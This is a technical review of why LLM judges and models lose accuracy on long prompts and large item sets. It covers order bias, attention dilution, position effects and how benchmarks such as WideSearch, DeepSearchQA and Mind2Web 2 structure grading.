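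Judges were more stable in other studies of long or technical documents. On research proposals, *Ideation Arena* (2026) reports that ten judges were consistent on 70.6% to 92.5% of pairs, while GPT-4o was consistent on only 45.0%. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three judges compare research reports under specific guidelines, such as which report is better reasoned. The winner reversed in 6.3% of comparisons for GPT-5.5, 13.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

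The CompareDR method, with GPT-5.5 as the main judge, agreed with a human reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, or 86%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the much lower LongJudgeBench average, for two reasons. CompareDR combines separate checks of each report with comparisons and looks up some of the claims. The reports also came from systems of very different quality, which makes many of the choices easier. Simply asking GPT-5.5 to compare the full reports gave 84% agreement, so CompareDR's extra steps added little on these pairs. CompareDR's 11 disagreements with the reviewer included all seven pairs that the reviewer had called ties.

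Order effects occur even with short outputs. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used short news summaries and forced four judges to pick a winner. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs before the researchers brought all summaries close to the same target length, and 57% afterward. With length nearly equal, swapping the order still reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Letting the judges answer "equal" and having them assess each criterion before deciding reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Many of the reversals had come from forcing judges to choose between summaries they could barely tell apart.

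## Is it the number of items or the number of tokens that does the damage?

Several experiments vary either the number of items or the number of tokens while holding the other roughly constant. Their tasks are mostly counting, answering questions and looking up facts, and none involves grading. Extra items usually reduced accuracy more than extra text that was easy to ignore, but some models also lost accuracy when only the text grew. A few statements that contradict the evidence can reduce accuracy more than thousands of neutral words.

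### Sixteen models and an exact total

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments in March 2026. They put between 2 and 2,000 short items in one prompt and asked 16 models for a single total, such as the number of positive film reviews. Each of the eight tasks was easy to do on a single item. They included spotting odd numbers, recognising English text, adding up the answers to simple sums, and telling Apple the company from the fruit.

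To rule out hard items, the researchers kept only those that the models had answered correctly when given one item at a time. Only nine of the 16 models took this screening test. The other seven, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are mostly stronger and would probably have passed too.

Success rates fell slightly between 20 and 100 items and dropped noticeably above 200. At 2,000 items, every model succeeded less than 20% of the time. Averaged over all tasks and set sizes, GPT-5 did best at 82% and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst at 38%.

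The researchers then made the items longer without adding anything to count. After each item they inserted a block of text, labelled as irrelevant, that repeated sentences such as "The grass is green" seven times. The average item grew from about 136 tokens to 326, but success rates at a given number of items stayed about the same. They tested 12 open or low-cost models with up to 1,000 items.

Success also correlated more strongly with the number of items (rank correlation −0.61) than with prompt length (−0.37). With the number of items fixed, the correlation with length was between −0.05 and 0.12 and never statistically significant.

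The correlations are weaker evidence than the padding test because they pool tasks that differ in both length and difficulty. The sums averaged fewer than five words each but were the hardest task at small set sizes. Pooling them with the other tasks could hide a harmful effect of length in those tasks.

### Was it a collapse?

Chen and colleagues call the drop at large set sizes a collapse, but their measure makes the change in the model look steeper than it is. A run succeeds only if its total is exactly right, so one mistake in 2,000 items can make it fail. The table shows how a model that is wrong on 0.1% of items at every set size would score. The last column accounts for opposite mistakes that cancel out, assuming both kinds are equally common.

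| Items | Every item right | Total right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 90% | 91% |
| 200 | 82% | 83% |
| 500 | 61% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 31% |

This imaginary model never gets worse at judging an item, but its results also fall slowly at first and then steeply. In the experiment, no model succeeded more than 40% of the time with 1,000 or more items. A constant per-item error rate slightly above 0.1% could produce results like those of the best models. The screening test can't rule out such a rate, because answering an item correctly once doesn't show that a model would do so 999 times in 1,000.

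The weaker models' results are harder to explain this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash took the screening test, so it had answered every item correctly when each was presented alone. To average 38% across the set sizes, it would need a constant error rate of at least 2% per item.

In a second version of the experiment, the same 12 models had to write down an answer for every item before giving the total. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong answer to at least one item in only 13.4% of runs, and those runs averaged 5.5 wrong answers. Many of its wrong totals therefore probably came from miscounting correct answers.

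Grok 4 Fast failed differently on the same screening test. Only 22.4% of its runs contained a wrong item, but those runs averaged 117 wrong items each. Given the sizes of the runs, that amounts to about 7% of all items. If the errors had been spread evenly at that rate, about 77% of runs would have contained at least one. They were concentrated in far fewer runs, so Grok's accuracy per item collapsed in some of them. It may have lost its place in the list and given each later item its neighbour's answer, which would turn one slip into dozens of errors.

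Unreadable outputs account for another part of the drop. In the second version, software couldn't parse nearly 30% of the outputs at 2,000 items. The researchers capped outputs at 20,000 tokens, which leaves ten tokens per item at that size, so the cap may have caused some of these failures. Models rarely warned the user about the problem. They left out items in 171 of 4,620 runs but suggested splitting the task in only 27 of those.

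### Totals that tolerate mistakes

A question that doesn't need an exact total is a better test of whether arithmetic explains the drop. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, October 2026) gave 15 models 2,000 items, always split 1,100 to 900 between two labels, and asked which label was more common. A model that labelled 90% of items correctly, with independent errors, would pick the wrong label about once in a billion tries.

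Two models rarely gave a readable answer. The other 13 averaged between 55% and 82% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy depended heavily on the order of the items. Across seven orderings of the same set, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy was at least 40 percentage points for all 13 models and about 90 for two. Models generally did best when the items with the majority label came first.

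A model that reads only the beginning of the list would behave like this. If it labelled the first 200 items perfectly and ignored the rest, it would be right about 92% of the time with the items in random order, always right with the majority items first, and always wrong with them last. Chen and colleagues read all 222 reasoning traces behind wrong answers from four models. In 72% of them, the model mostly worked through items from the start and typically stopped within the first 200. A trace may omit some of what a model computes, but together with the order effect, the traces are good evidence that models skip items in large sets, which small independent errors can't account for.

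In the March study, shuffling the items made little difference. The two findings are compatible because a random shuffle spreads both labels through the list, so any part of it is a fair sample. Such a sample can show which label is in the majority but can't give an exact total.

The output limit was again 20,000 tokens. When it was raised to 100,000 for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, far fewer outputs were unreadable, but the order of the items still mattered a great deal. Telling models to work through the items in groups and add up the subtotals didn't reliably help.

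Miscounting was also a large part of the problem in *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that asks questions about large collections of short texts. Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens, even though the benchmark gives 75% of the marks for a count that is off by one and 56% for a count that is off by two. The researchers then gave four of the models the correct label next to each text, so that they only had to find the relevant texts and count them. Scores rose by just 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain wasn't consistently larger for longer inputs, so an accumulation of labelling errors was not the main reason for the drop in scores on longer inputs.

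Some models failed by not answering. With 256,000 tokens of input, GPT-5.2 attempted 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. In 64% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit before answering. Oolong can't separate the effect of the number of items from that of the number of tokens, because its longer inputs contain more texts.

Some models can handle many steps in one request. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list that paired each word with a number and asked them to add up the numbers for specified words. GPT-5 handled 2,176 words in one request with a success rate of at least 80%, which corresponds to a constant error rate of about 0.01% per word. Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Looking up a number is easier than classifying a review, so these figures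 don't show how many reviews a judge can handle.

Sinha and colleagues also found that models without a reasoning mode became less accurate in later turns when they received one word per turn. Inserting wrong totals into the conversation history made them even less accurate, so past mistakes were causing new ones. The Qwen3 models didn't show this effect when they reasoned before answering. A judge that writes hundreds of verdicts in one call without reasoning might have the same problem.

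### More text, same question

Other experiments keep the question fixed and add only text. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) tested models on true-or-false questions that required combining two facts. Average accuracy across five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68% as the input grew to 3,000 tokens. Accuracy dropped even when the added text was only copies of the two relevant paragraphs, though less for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Passages from unrelated books generally lowered accuracy more than paragraphs from similar questions. Some models also answered "false" more often as the input grew. A judge with that tendency would reject more correct entries in a long prompt.

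Those models are now old, and 3,000 tokens is a short prompt by current standards. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested inputs ten times as long, placing essays between the facts and the question, and checked whether the models could still find the relevant text. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions word for word, but its accuracy on the questions fell by 24.2%.

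Replacing the essays with blank space usually reduced the harm but didn't remove it. The harm was smaller for the larger commercial models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics problems and 1 point on the exam questions. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics and lost 4 on the exam questions.

Du and colleagues then hid the padding from two small open models but kept the gap it had occupied, so the facts and the question stayed far apart. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 points at 30,000 tokens. They concluded that length itself lowers accuracy, even when nothing distracts the model.

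Liu (2026) disputes that test in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had to find a four-digit code in a long prompt. It was right 96% to 99% of the time when the prompt included 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. When the same filler was present but hidden, accuracy fell to around 50%. Hiding text leaves gaps that never occur in training, so the loss may come from the gaps rather than length.

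Blank space is also unusual input. On exam questions, 4,096 tokens of ordinary filler lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while as much blank space lowered it to 36.0%. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Liu didn't test visible filler on exam questions beyond about 4,000 tokens, and Du and colleagues had found losses with ordinary essays. Length may have little effect on looking up a fact but a larger effect on reasoning with it.

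Contradictory text lowered accuracy far more in Liu's test. When the filler sentences had the same format as the one with the code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Nearly all the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same word. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models tested were right at least 97% of the time if no sentence contradicted the correct one, and 25% to 52% of the time if at least one did. All five were small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

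This helps explain why padding did so little in the March study by Chen and colleagues. The padding was repetitive, was labelled as irrelevant and contained nothing that a model could mistake for a film review. The result shows that models can ignore obvious filler, but not that they can ignore 200 extra words of plausible text about each item.

Newer models can often look up facts in long prompts with little loss of accuracy. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models recalled 98% to 100% of the facts in prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, whatever the format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku recalled 38% of the facts from plain text but 82% to 87% from three other formats.

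Performance on harder tasks still drops when the prompt includes other material. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave recent reasoning models olympiad mathematics problems together with a long irrelevant text or another task. Performance fell by 9% to 15%, and the models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens for the same problems. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges also reasoned less in joint calls, but without a matching loss of accuracy.

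Fact-checking is closer to grading. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), accuracy was typically lower with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens of context than with 2,000, even though the context always contained the evidence. Qwen3-32B was the most stable of the models.

### More documents, same length

*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse experiment, which varies the number of documents and keeps the number of tokens nearly constant. It used questions that a model can answer by combining two to four Wikipedia passages. The original prompts contained 20 passages, most of which were on related topics but didn't help answer the question. The researchers removed some of these unhelpful passages and extended the remaining ones with more text from the same Wikipedia articles, so that the total length and the position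 of the useful text hardly changed.

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 scored 5% to 10% better on average with fewer documents, while Qwen2 scored about the same. When the extra documents were random instead of related, the larger models improved as more were added. The related documents were probably harmful because a model could confuse them with the useful ones.

Levy and colleagues varied the number of documents that the model had to ignore. The March study varied the number of items that the model had to process, which is also what changes when a judge has a longer list of entries to grade. The 5% to 10% fall from extra distractors is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would handle extra items, but both experiments show that total length isn't the only cause of lost accuracy.

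Longer items can greatly reduce accuracy when the model has to use the added text. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models had to report the latest value of a word whose value kept changing. Lengthening each value from one word to ten pushed accuracy below 40% for every model, although the number of tracked words and updates stayed the same. Part of this could be because a ten-word answer has more places to go wrong. But longer items clearly did harm here without any increase in their number. The model had to repeat the whole value, so it couldn't skip the added words as it could skip a sentence about grass.

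### What carries over to grading

In the experiment closest to joint grading, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026, *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*) had eight models label 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. Human coders had already labelled the tweets, and the researchers measured accuracy on each one, so the result did not depend on the models counting correctly or matching an exact total.

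Six of the eight models lost less than two percentage points when the batch size rose from one tweet per call to 100. At 1,000 tweets, the Google and Alibaba models had lost three to four points. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no more than 1.1 points at any size. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more, partly because many of their outputs were unreadable. Batches of 1,000 leave only a few calls per model, so the results at that size are the least certain.

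These losses are much smaller than the fall in success rates in the March study, even at similar set sizes. A model that mislabels 4% of 1,000 tweets would almost never get an exact total right, but its labels would still be useful. Accuracy per item declined slowly for most of these models and collapsed for only two.

Pipal and colleagues also tested whether extra decisions or extra text lowered accuracy. In batches of 25 tweets, they asked for 25 labels per tweet, such as its topic and whether it was sarcastic. Accuracy was lower than when they asked for one label, by 1.6 to 6.1 points for seven models and by 15.5 points for GPT-5-nano. When they asked for only four labels and added background text to keep the prompt equally long, every model did about as well as with a short prompt asking for four. For short texts at least, the extra decisions lowered accuracy.

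Tweets are short, however, and graded outputs are often longer. Longer items may partly explain why Korikov and colleagues found large losses with only 90 search passages per call, but their models were also older and their task was different. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) suggests that older models can also handle many items when the task suits them. GPT-4o became clearly less accurate at 1,000 texts per call, but in more than half of the prompt designs tested with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy was highest with more than one text per call.

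Counting errors matter less for grading than for the tasks in the March study, because software can add up a judge's verdicts, but skipped items matter more. A judge that gives each row of the concert table its own verdict may just repeat "correct" without comparing the venues. A judge that gives one verdict on the whole table could stop after 200 rows, and nothing in its output would show it.

The findings on distractors suggest that similar entries are riskier than long ones. Many rows of the concert table share a city, so a judge could compare an agent's venue with the reference venue for another night in that city. Rows with clearly different dates may be safe, because sentences that shared only a format with the right one did little harm in Liu's test, though that test used short prompts and small models.

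Unreadable output can be a problem even in small sets. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) tested ten texts per prompt on political science classification tasks. On one task, GPT-5.5 returned unusable output for 68% of the items, and on another, Gemma 4 26B did so for 72%. These were among the worst cases, but they show that a set size that works for one task can fail on another.

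## Can attention and position inside the prompt explain the errors?

Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. A single relevant word can have less influence as the prompt grows, and its position can matter too. Either effect could make a judge less accurate on a large set. However, the most direct evidence concerns a different fault, in which the order of two short answers changes the verdict.

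### How attention works

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and updates them in a series of layers. At first, the numbers for "Wembley" encode little more than the word's general meaning. After several layers, they may also encode that Wembley is the venue an agent gave for a particular night. Attention carries such information from one token to another.

Each layer contains several attention heads. For the token being processed, a head gives a score to that token and to every earlier one, with higher scores for tokens that match a pattern the head learned in training. A function called softmax then turns the scores s₁ to s_N into weights that add up to 1:

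weight of token i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_N)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The head combines information from all N tokens in proportion to these weights. Because the weights have a fixed total, every extra token takes some weight from the others.

### How the weight shrinks

Suppose one relevant token scores g points higher than each of the N − 1 other tokens, which all have the same score. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the others' shared term gives the relevant token's weight:

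e^g / (e^g + N − 1).

| Tokens (N) | Weight when g = 5 | g needed for a weight of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 11.5 |

For a token to keep a fixed weight w, its lead must be g = ln(N − 1) + ln(w/(1 − w)), which grows by about 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in prompt length. In the concert example, a lead of 5 gives a token 23% of the weight in the 500-token prompt with ten venues, but only 1.3% in the 10,960-token prompt with all 533.

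Similar entries reduce the relevant token's attention weight much faster than neutral text does. Suppose the relevant token scores 10 points higher than each of 9,999 neutral tokens, which gives it 69% of the weight. If ten of those tokens instead belong to similar entries and score only one point below it, its weight falls to 19%. Those ten tokens get 72%, and the other 9,989 share 9%. This fits Liu's finding that contradictory sentences did far more damage than filler, although that experiment didn't measure attention.

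### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one head in one layer, but a model has many heads and layers. An early layer could gather the details of each row into a single token, so a later head's attention would be split among only 533 rows. With a lead of 5, the right row would then get 22% of the weight instead of 1.3%. A small weight can also be enough if the contributions of unrelated tokens largely cancel out.

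Training on many long prompts can teach a model to produce larger gaps between attention scores. A judge that reasons before answering can also copy the relevant row from the prompt into its reasoning. Du and colleagues similarly propose prompting the model to recite the evidence before solving the problem.

### A proof and its limits

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2024) proves that attention dilution must eventually happen in standard models. If δ is the gap between an attention head's highest and lowest scores and N is the number of tokens, no token's weight can exceed e^δ/N. A model with a fixed vocabulary has bounded scores, so δ is also bounded and every weight approaches zero as N grows.

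The proof doesn't establish how long a prompt has to be before this matters. In a test of the small model Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of computer code, the gap δ averaged 5.69 across its heads. At that length, a head with the average gap can give a single token at most 7% of the weight. But the largest gap was 14.78, which would allow one token to keep half the weight among 2.6 million tokens. These are upper limits, because a large gap may come from one very low score instead of one very high one. Still, a judge might need only a few sharp heads to find the right row.

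A separate test used a tiny model with one attention head, trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 81.3% on 256, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. The attention weights spread out as the sets grew, but this dilution may not account for the whole decline. Larger sets drawn from the same range also have a smaller gap between the two largest items, which makes the task harder. The biggest sets were also about a thousand times larger than any in training, and a judge trained on long prompts wouldn't normally face such a large increase.

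### Distances that models rarely see in training

Dilution is only one reason a model may use less text than fits in its context window, the maximum input it accepts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 review, also attributes this to the rarity of long distances between tokens in training and to limits in how models encode position.

An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, tested the effect of distances between tokens that are rare in training. Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which makes attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. A text of L tokens contains L − i pairs that are i tokens apart, so a 2,048-token text has 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair at the maximum distance. Short documents make long distances rarer still. In a commonly used training dataset cut into 2,048-token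 pieces, less than 5% of token pairs were 1,536 or more tokens apart.

The researchers trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one on texts of up to 2,048 tokens and the other on texts of up to about 4,000. They hid four six-digit numbers in longer and longer texts and recorded the greatest length at which each model could still find at least two. Both models reached 1,280 tokens after about 100 billion training examples of that distance, which suggests that the number of training examples at a given distance matters more than the maximum training length.

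The proposed remedy, STRING, replaces rarely trained distances with shorter, frequently trained ones when the model runs. It raised scores on the four-number test by an average of 18 points across seven open models, without further training. Because only the position information changed, the gain is good evidence that poorly trained distances caused some of the failures.

Rare distances between tokens probably don't explain the errors on the concert table. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a window of 128,000 tokens, got much worse only at distances above 90,000 tokens, and the joint prompt for the venues has 10,960 tokens. Rare distances are more likely to be a problem for agent logs of several hundred thousand tokens.

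### Changing the model's design

Veličković and colleagues tried to reduce dilution by adjusting softmax's temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax turns them into weights. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between scores, and their method does this when attention is spread too widely. Accuracy on 1,024 items rose only from 53.8% to 57.7%. They also describe earlier work that multiplies scores by the logarithm of the number of items, which is close to the scaling implied by the dilution formula.

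Some alternatives to standard attention don't divide a fixed total weight among the tokens. Sigmoid attention weights each token independently, so extra tokens don't automatically take weight from the relevant one, but it makes ranking items harder. Selective attention, published in 2025, removes tokens that the model no longer needs. Veličković and colleagues note that such alternatives had not matched standard attention's success in large models.

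Attention can also be too sharp. *SSA* (2025) proposes another scoring function to stop very large input values from causing softmax to put nearly all the weight on one token, even an irrelevant one. A judge with this fault might attend to the wrong row of a table and ignore the right one.

More training on long texts can reduce position-related errors without changing the model's design. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked the Hunyuan-A13B model through such training. At first, the model had particular trouble retrieving facts placed 30% to 80% of the way through texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, but this weakness shrank substantially as training continued.

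### Is the middle still lost?

Nelson Liu and colleagues documented that weakness in the 2023 paper "Lost in the Middle". They gave models a question and a set of retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that document. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, with models such as GPT-3.5 answering best when the document came at the beginning or end.

Model design and training can both contribute to this curve. Models that write text one token at a time use a causal mask, which stops each token from drawing on later ones, so early tokens can influence everything that follows. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained small models on data in which the useful item was equally likely to appear at any position. The models still favoured early positions, and those with more layers did so more strongly. RoPE partly counteracts this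 by increasing the focus on recent tokens. *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (2025) produced the U-shape by training models on both tasks that required recalling earlier material and tasks that mostly required recalling the latest material.

Recent models often show no such curve on simple lookups. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found none when Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions near the limit of its context window. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) tested lists of up to ten instructions and found that models followed fewer of them as the list grew, but generally didn't neglect the middle ones. Having more instructions in the middle therefore couldn't explain the decline.

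Position can still matter in harder tasks. The small Qwen judge became more permissive mainly in the early and middle parts of a rubric, and the 2024 models that scored 90 search passages in one call did worst near the end. Neither pattern is U-shaped. Shuffling the items made little difference to totals in the March study by Chen and colleagues. Where a judge does worst therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, so moving important items to the beginning and end of a list is not a reliable fix.

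### What Context Rot adds

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a widely known report on long prompts, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that performance fell as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma benefits commercially from this conclusion because it sells retrieval software, which selects a small part of a large collection to put in the prompt. But it released its code, so others can check the results.

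The models answered questions about chat histories averaging 113,000 tokens, then answered them again from prompts of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. All did better with the short prompts. This comparison overstates how much retrieval would help, because Chroma built the short prompts from existing labels and manual adjustments, while real retrieval software has to find the relevant parts itself and will sometimes miss them.

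The tests that hide one sentence in a long text are more informative about the cause. Accuracy fell faster with length when the hidden sentence was less similar in meaning to the question. Dilution predicts this pattern if a weaker match means a smaller lead in attention score, because a smaller lead loses more attention weight as the prompt grows. When the prompt grows from 100 to 10,000 tokens, a lead of 10 drops from nearly 100% of the weight to 69%, while a lead of 7 drops from 92% to 10%.

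The simple formula also doesn't explain why models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which left its length about the same. Something about coherent text must have affected the scores or the later processing. The position of the target sentence made no notable difference across 11 placements. In a separate test, models had to copy a long run of repeated words containing one odd word, and they placed the odd word most accurately when it came early. Chroma acknowledges that it doesn't explain the mechanism behind any of these results.

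### Does order bias grow with length?

*Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which is unrelated to Soumik's paper, is the largest study of whether long prompts make judges rely more on position. In more than 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges, how often swapping two answers changed the verdict was only very weakly related to the length of the material, but it depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers. One of the two datasets was based on MT-Bench, whose answers are short, so the result may not extend to long reports.

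LongJudgeBench includes longer texts but doesn't break down its order-swap results by length. Averaged over the eight judges, swapping the order of the texts reversed 37% of verdicts on creative writing and 38% on medical reviews, which are about a third longer. Five judges reversed their verdicts more often on the reviews, and three did so less often. The two datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, so this comparison shows at most that any effect of length was too small to stand out.

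The number of answers may matter more than their length. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), judges' order bias grew as they compared more answers at once. Some of that increase could occur because random guesses match less often when there are more answers. Suppose a judge guesses on 40% of questions and is consistent on the rest. After a reordering, its guesses would pick the same answer half the time with two answers, but only a quarter of the time with four. Its overall consistency would fall from 80% to 70% without any change in how it processes the prompt.

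Zarei and colleagues' test on news summaries showed that short texts can also produce strong order effects. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders 52 times as often as it chose whichever came second in both. When the article came last, it favoured the second summary by 3.6 to 1. A fixed preference for the first or last answer can't explain this reversal, and neither can dilution, because the amount of text stayed the same. Attention that weakens with distance could explain it, since one summary is always closer to the article.

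### Direct evidence from inside the judge

To show that attention causes an error, researchers have to change the attention and see whether the verdict changes. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, did this for order bias in 41 open judges. Switching off a small set of attention heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%.

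Attention carried some of the bias, but more of it passed through the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Attention may bring in information about position that the feed-forward layers then turn into a preference.

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed order bias by changing how attention works. The method lets two answers attend to each other equally and assigns their positions by relevance rather than prompt order, so the verdict is the same in either order. It also raised accuracy on pairs of reasoning answers by 8 to 10 percentage points. Attention and position encoding therefore caused some wrong verdicts, though the benchmark answers tested are usually only a few hundred tokens long.

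Some errors arise even when the useful information is available inside the model. Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested 50 judges on pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with the human label only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' internal activations reached 84.6%, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. Answers in this benchmark average about 106 tokens, so dilution in a long prompt can't explain these errors. The classifier had no advantage on two tasks that are closer to checking a list, where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

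### The experiment that would test dilution

None of these interventions explains why a judge that grades a row correctly in a short table might get it wrong in a long one. Researchers could collect rows that an open model grades correctly among ten venues but wrongly among 533, then compare the model's attention to each row in the two prompts. Lower attention in the long prompt would be consistent with dilution, but it could also be a side effect of some other failure.

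The decisive test would be to restore that attention artificially. By the simple formula, lengthening the prompt from 500 to 10,960 tokens cancels about 3.1 points of a token's lead in attention score. Researchers could add 3.1 to the relevant row's scores in the heads that normally pick it out, then check whether the verdict becomes correct. As a control, they could give the same boost to an unrelated row or to random heads. They would also need to vary the row's distance from the verdict separately from the prompt's length, because the two causes call for different remedies.

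*Beyond Scores* (2026) offers a way to find the right heads. It studied judges that score summaries, using pairs of clean and altered inputs. Its method, activation patching, copies internal activations from the clean run into the altered one and measures

effect = (X_patched − X_altered) / (X_clean − X_altered),

where X is a measure of the judge's rating. A value of 1 means that the copied activations fully restored the clean rating, and 0 means that they changed nothing. The study also switched off each model's 1,024 heads one at a time. For the concert table, the ten-row prompt would serve as the clean run and the 533-row prompt as the altered one.

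If the boost corrected most of the errors, dilution would be a strong explanation. If it corrected few, the judge would more likely be skipping rows, losing its place or keeping its answer to its usual length.

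## How can a large result set be graded more accurately?

The grading procedure can prevent many of a judge's errors on long lists, even though it isn't yet clear why a judge fails on a particular list. Software can do the matching and counting so that the judge has fewer decisions to make, and those decisions can be split across calls so that each call covers only a few. Three benchmarks for search agents divide the work between software and judge in different ways.

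### WideSearch: rules first, then a judge

Wong and colleagues grade a table in stages. An answer scores zero if software can't read it as a table or if its columns don't correspond to the reference's. Software then removes stray spaces, standardises special characters and joins the agent's rows to the reference rows by a key, such as the date of a concert. The join shows which rows match, which are missing and which are extra. Fixed rules check exact text, numbers, dates and web links in the matched rows. The judge checks only the columns where correct answers can differ in wording.

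The agent and the reference may use different names for the same row, so a language model first maps one list of names onto the other. In a published example, it maps "o3 (high)" to "O3" and "doubao-1.6" to "Seed-Thinking v1.6". The model compares both full lists in one call, so longer lists give it more chances to make a false match, and one false match can make the grades wrong for every cell in a row.

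The judge also uses joint grading. It receives a whole column of numbered pairs, comments on each in turn and then returns a 0 or 1 for each. If an agent finds all 533 concerts, the judge checks 533 cities in one call and 533 venues in another. In the published sample of a judge's answer, it writes "Same as above" for repeated pairs. This is harmless when the pairs are identical, but a judge that does the same for pairs that are only similar has stopped comparing them. Many pairs repeat because concerts often take place at the same venue on consecutive nights. Software could send each distinct pair only once, so that the judge has no repeats to skip, but one wrong verdict would then apply to every row with that pair.

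To test the pipeline, Wong and colleagues had experts grade the cells in one commercial system's answers to the 200 tasks. The pipeline's agreement with the experts was 98.0% with GPT-4.1, the default judge, and ranged from 97.8% to 98.3% across four judges. These figures include cells graded by rules instead of by the judge. If the rules graded half the cells without a mistake, the judge's error rate on the other half would be 4%, twice the pipeline's overall rate of 2%.

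Agreement on new tasks would probably be lower, because while building the benchmark, the researchers revised any task on which the automatic and human scores, again for answers from commercial systems, were less than 95% similar. They also don't break the agreement down by table size, so the 98% doesn't show that the judge is as accurate on a column of 533 cells as on a column of 20.

### DeepSearchQA: one call for the whole answer

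Gupta and colleagues leave nearly all the matching to the judge, which marks each reference entry as found or not found in the agent's full response and then lists any extra answers. Each verdict includes the name of its reference entry, so software can detect whether the judge skipped any.

Software can't detect when the judge leaves an extra answer out of its list. Suppose the reference has 20 entries and an agent returns 40, of which 20 are correct. Its precision is 50% and its F1 is 67%. If the judge lists only ten of the 20 wrong entries, the measured precision rises to 67% and F1 to 80%. Scores can therefore be inflated most when long answers are padded with guesses. Splitting the agent's response into numbered entries first, and requiring a verdict on each, would let software detect these omissions.

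The paper reports no comparison between the judge and human graders at any set size. Three reviewers independently researched each question, but this tests the reference answers rather than the judge's grading.

### Mind2Web 2: a tree of small checks

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) grades each of its 130 search tasks with a separate program. The program breaks the task into a tree of yes-or-no checks, 34 on average and 357 at most. One language-model tool extracts details such as names, prices and links from the agent's answer. Another, the verifier, makes each check, such as whether a cited page supports a stated price. Both tools use OpenAI's o4-mini, and ordinary code combines the verdicts.

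Some checks are critical, which means that failing one fails the whole branch. The score of a branch is

- 0 if any critical part scores below 1;
- otherwise, the average score of the non-critical parts, or 1 if there are none.

One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. An answer with four of the five pieces right scores 0.8 if it passes the budget check, but 0 if the judge wrongly fails it on that check. Extra votes therefore help most on critical checks like this one.

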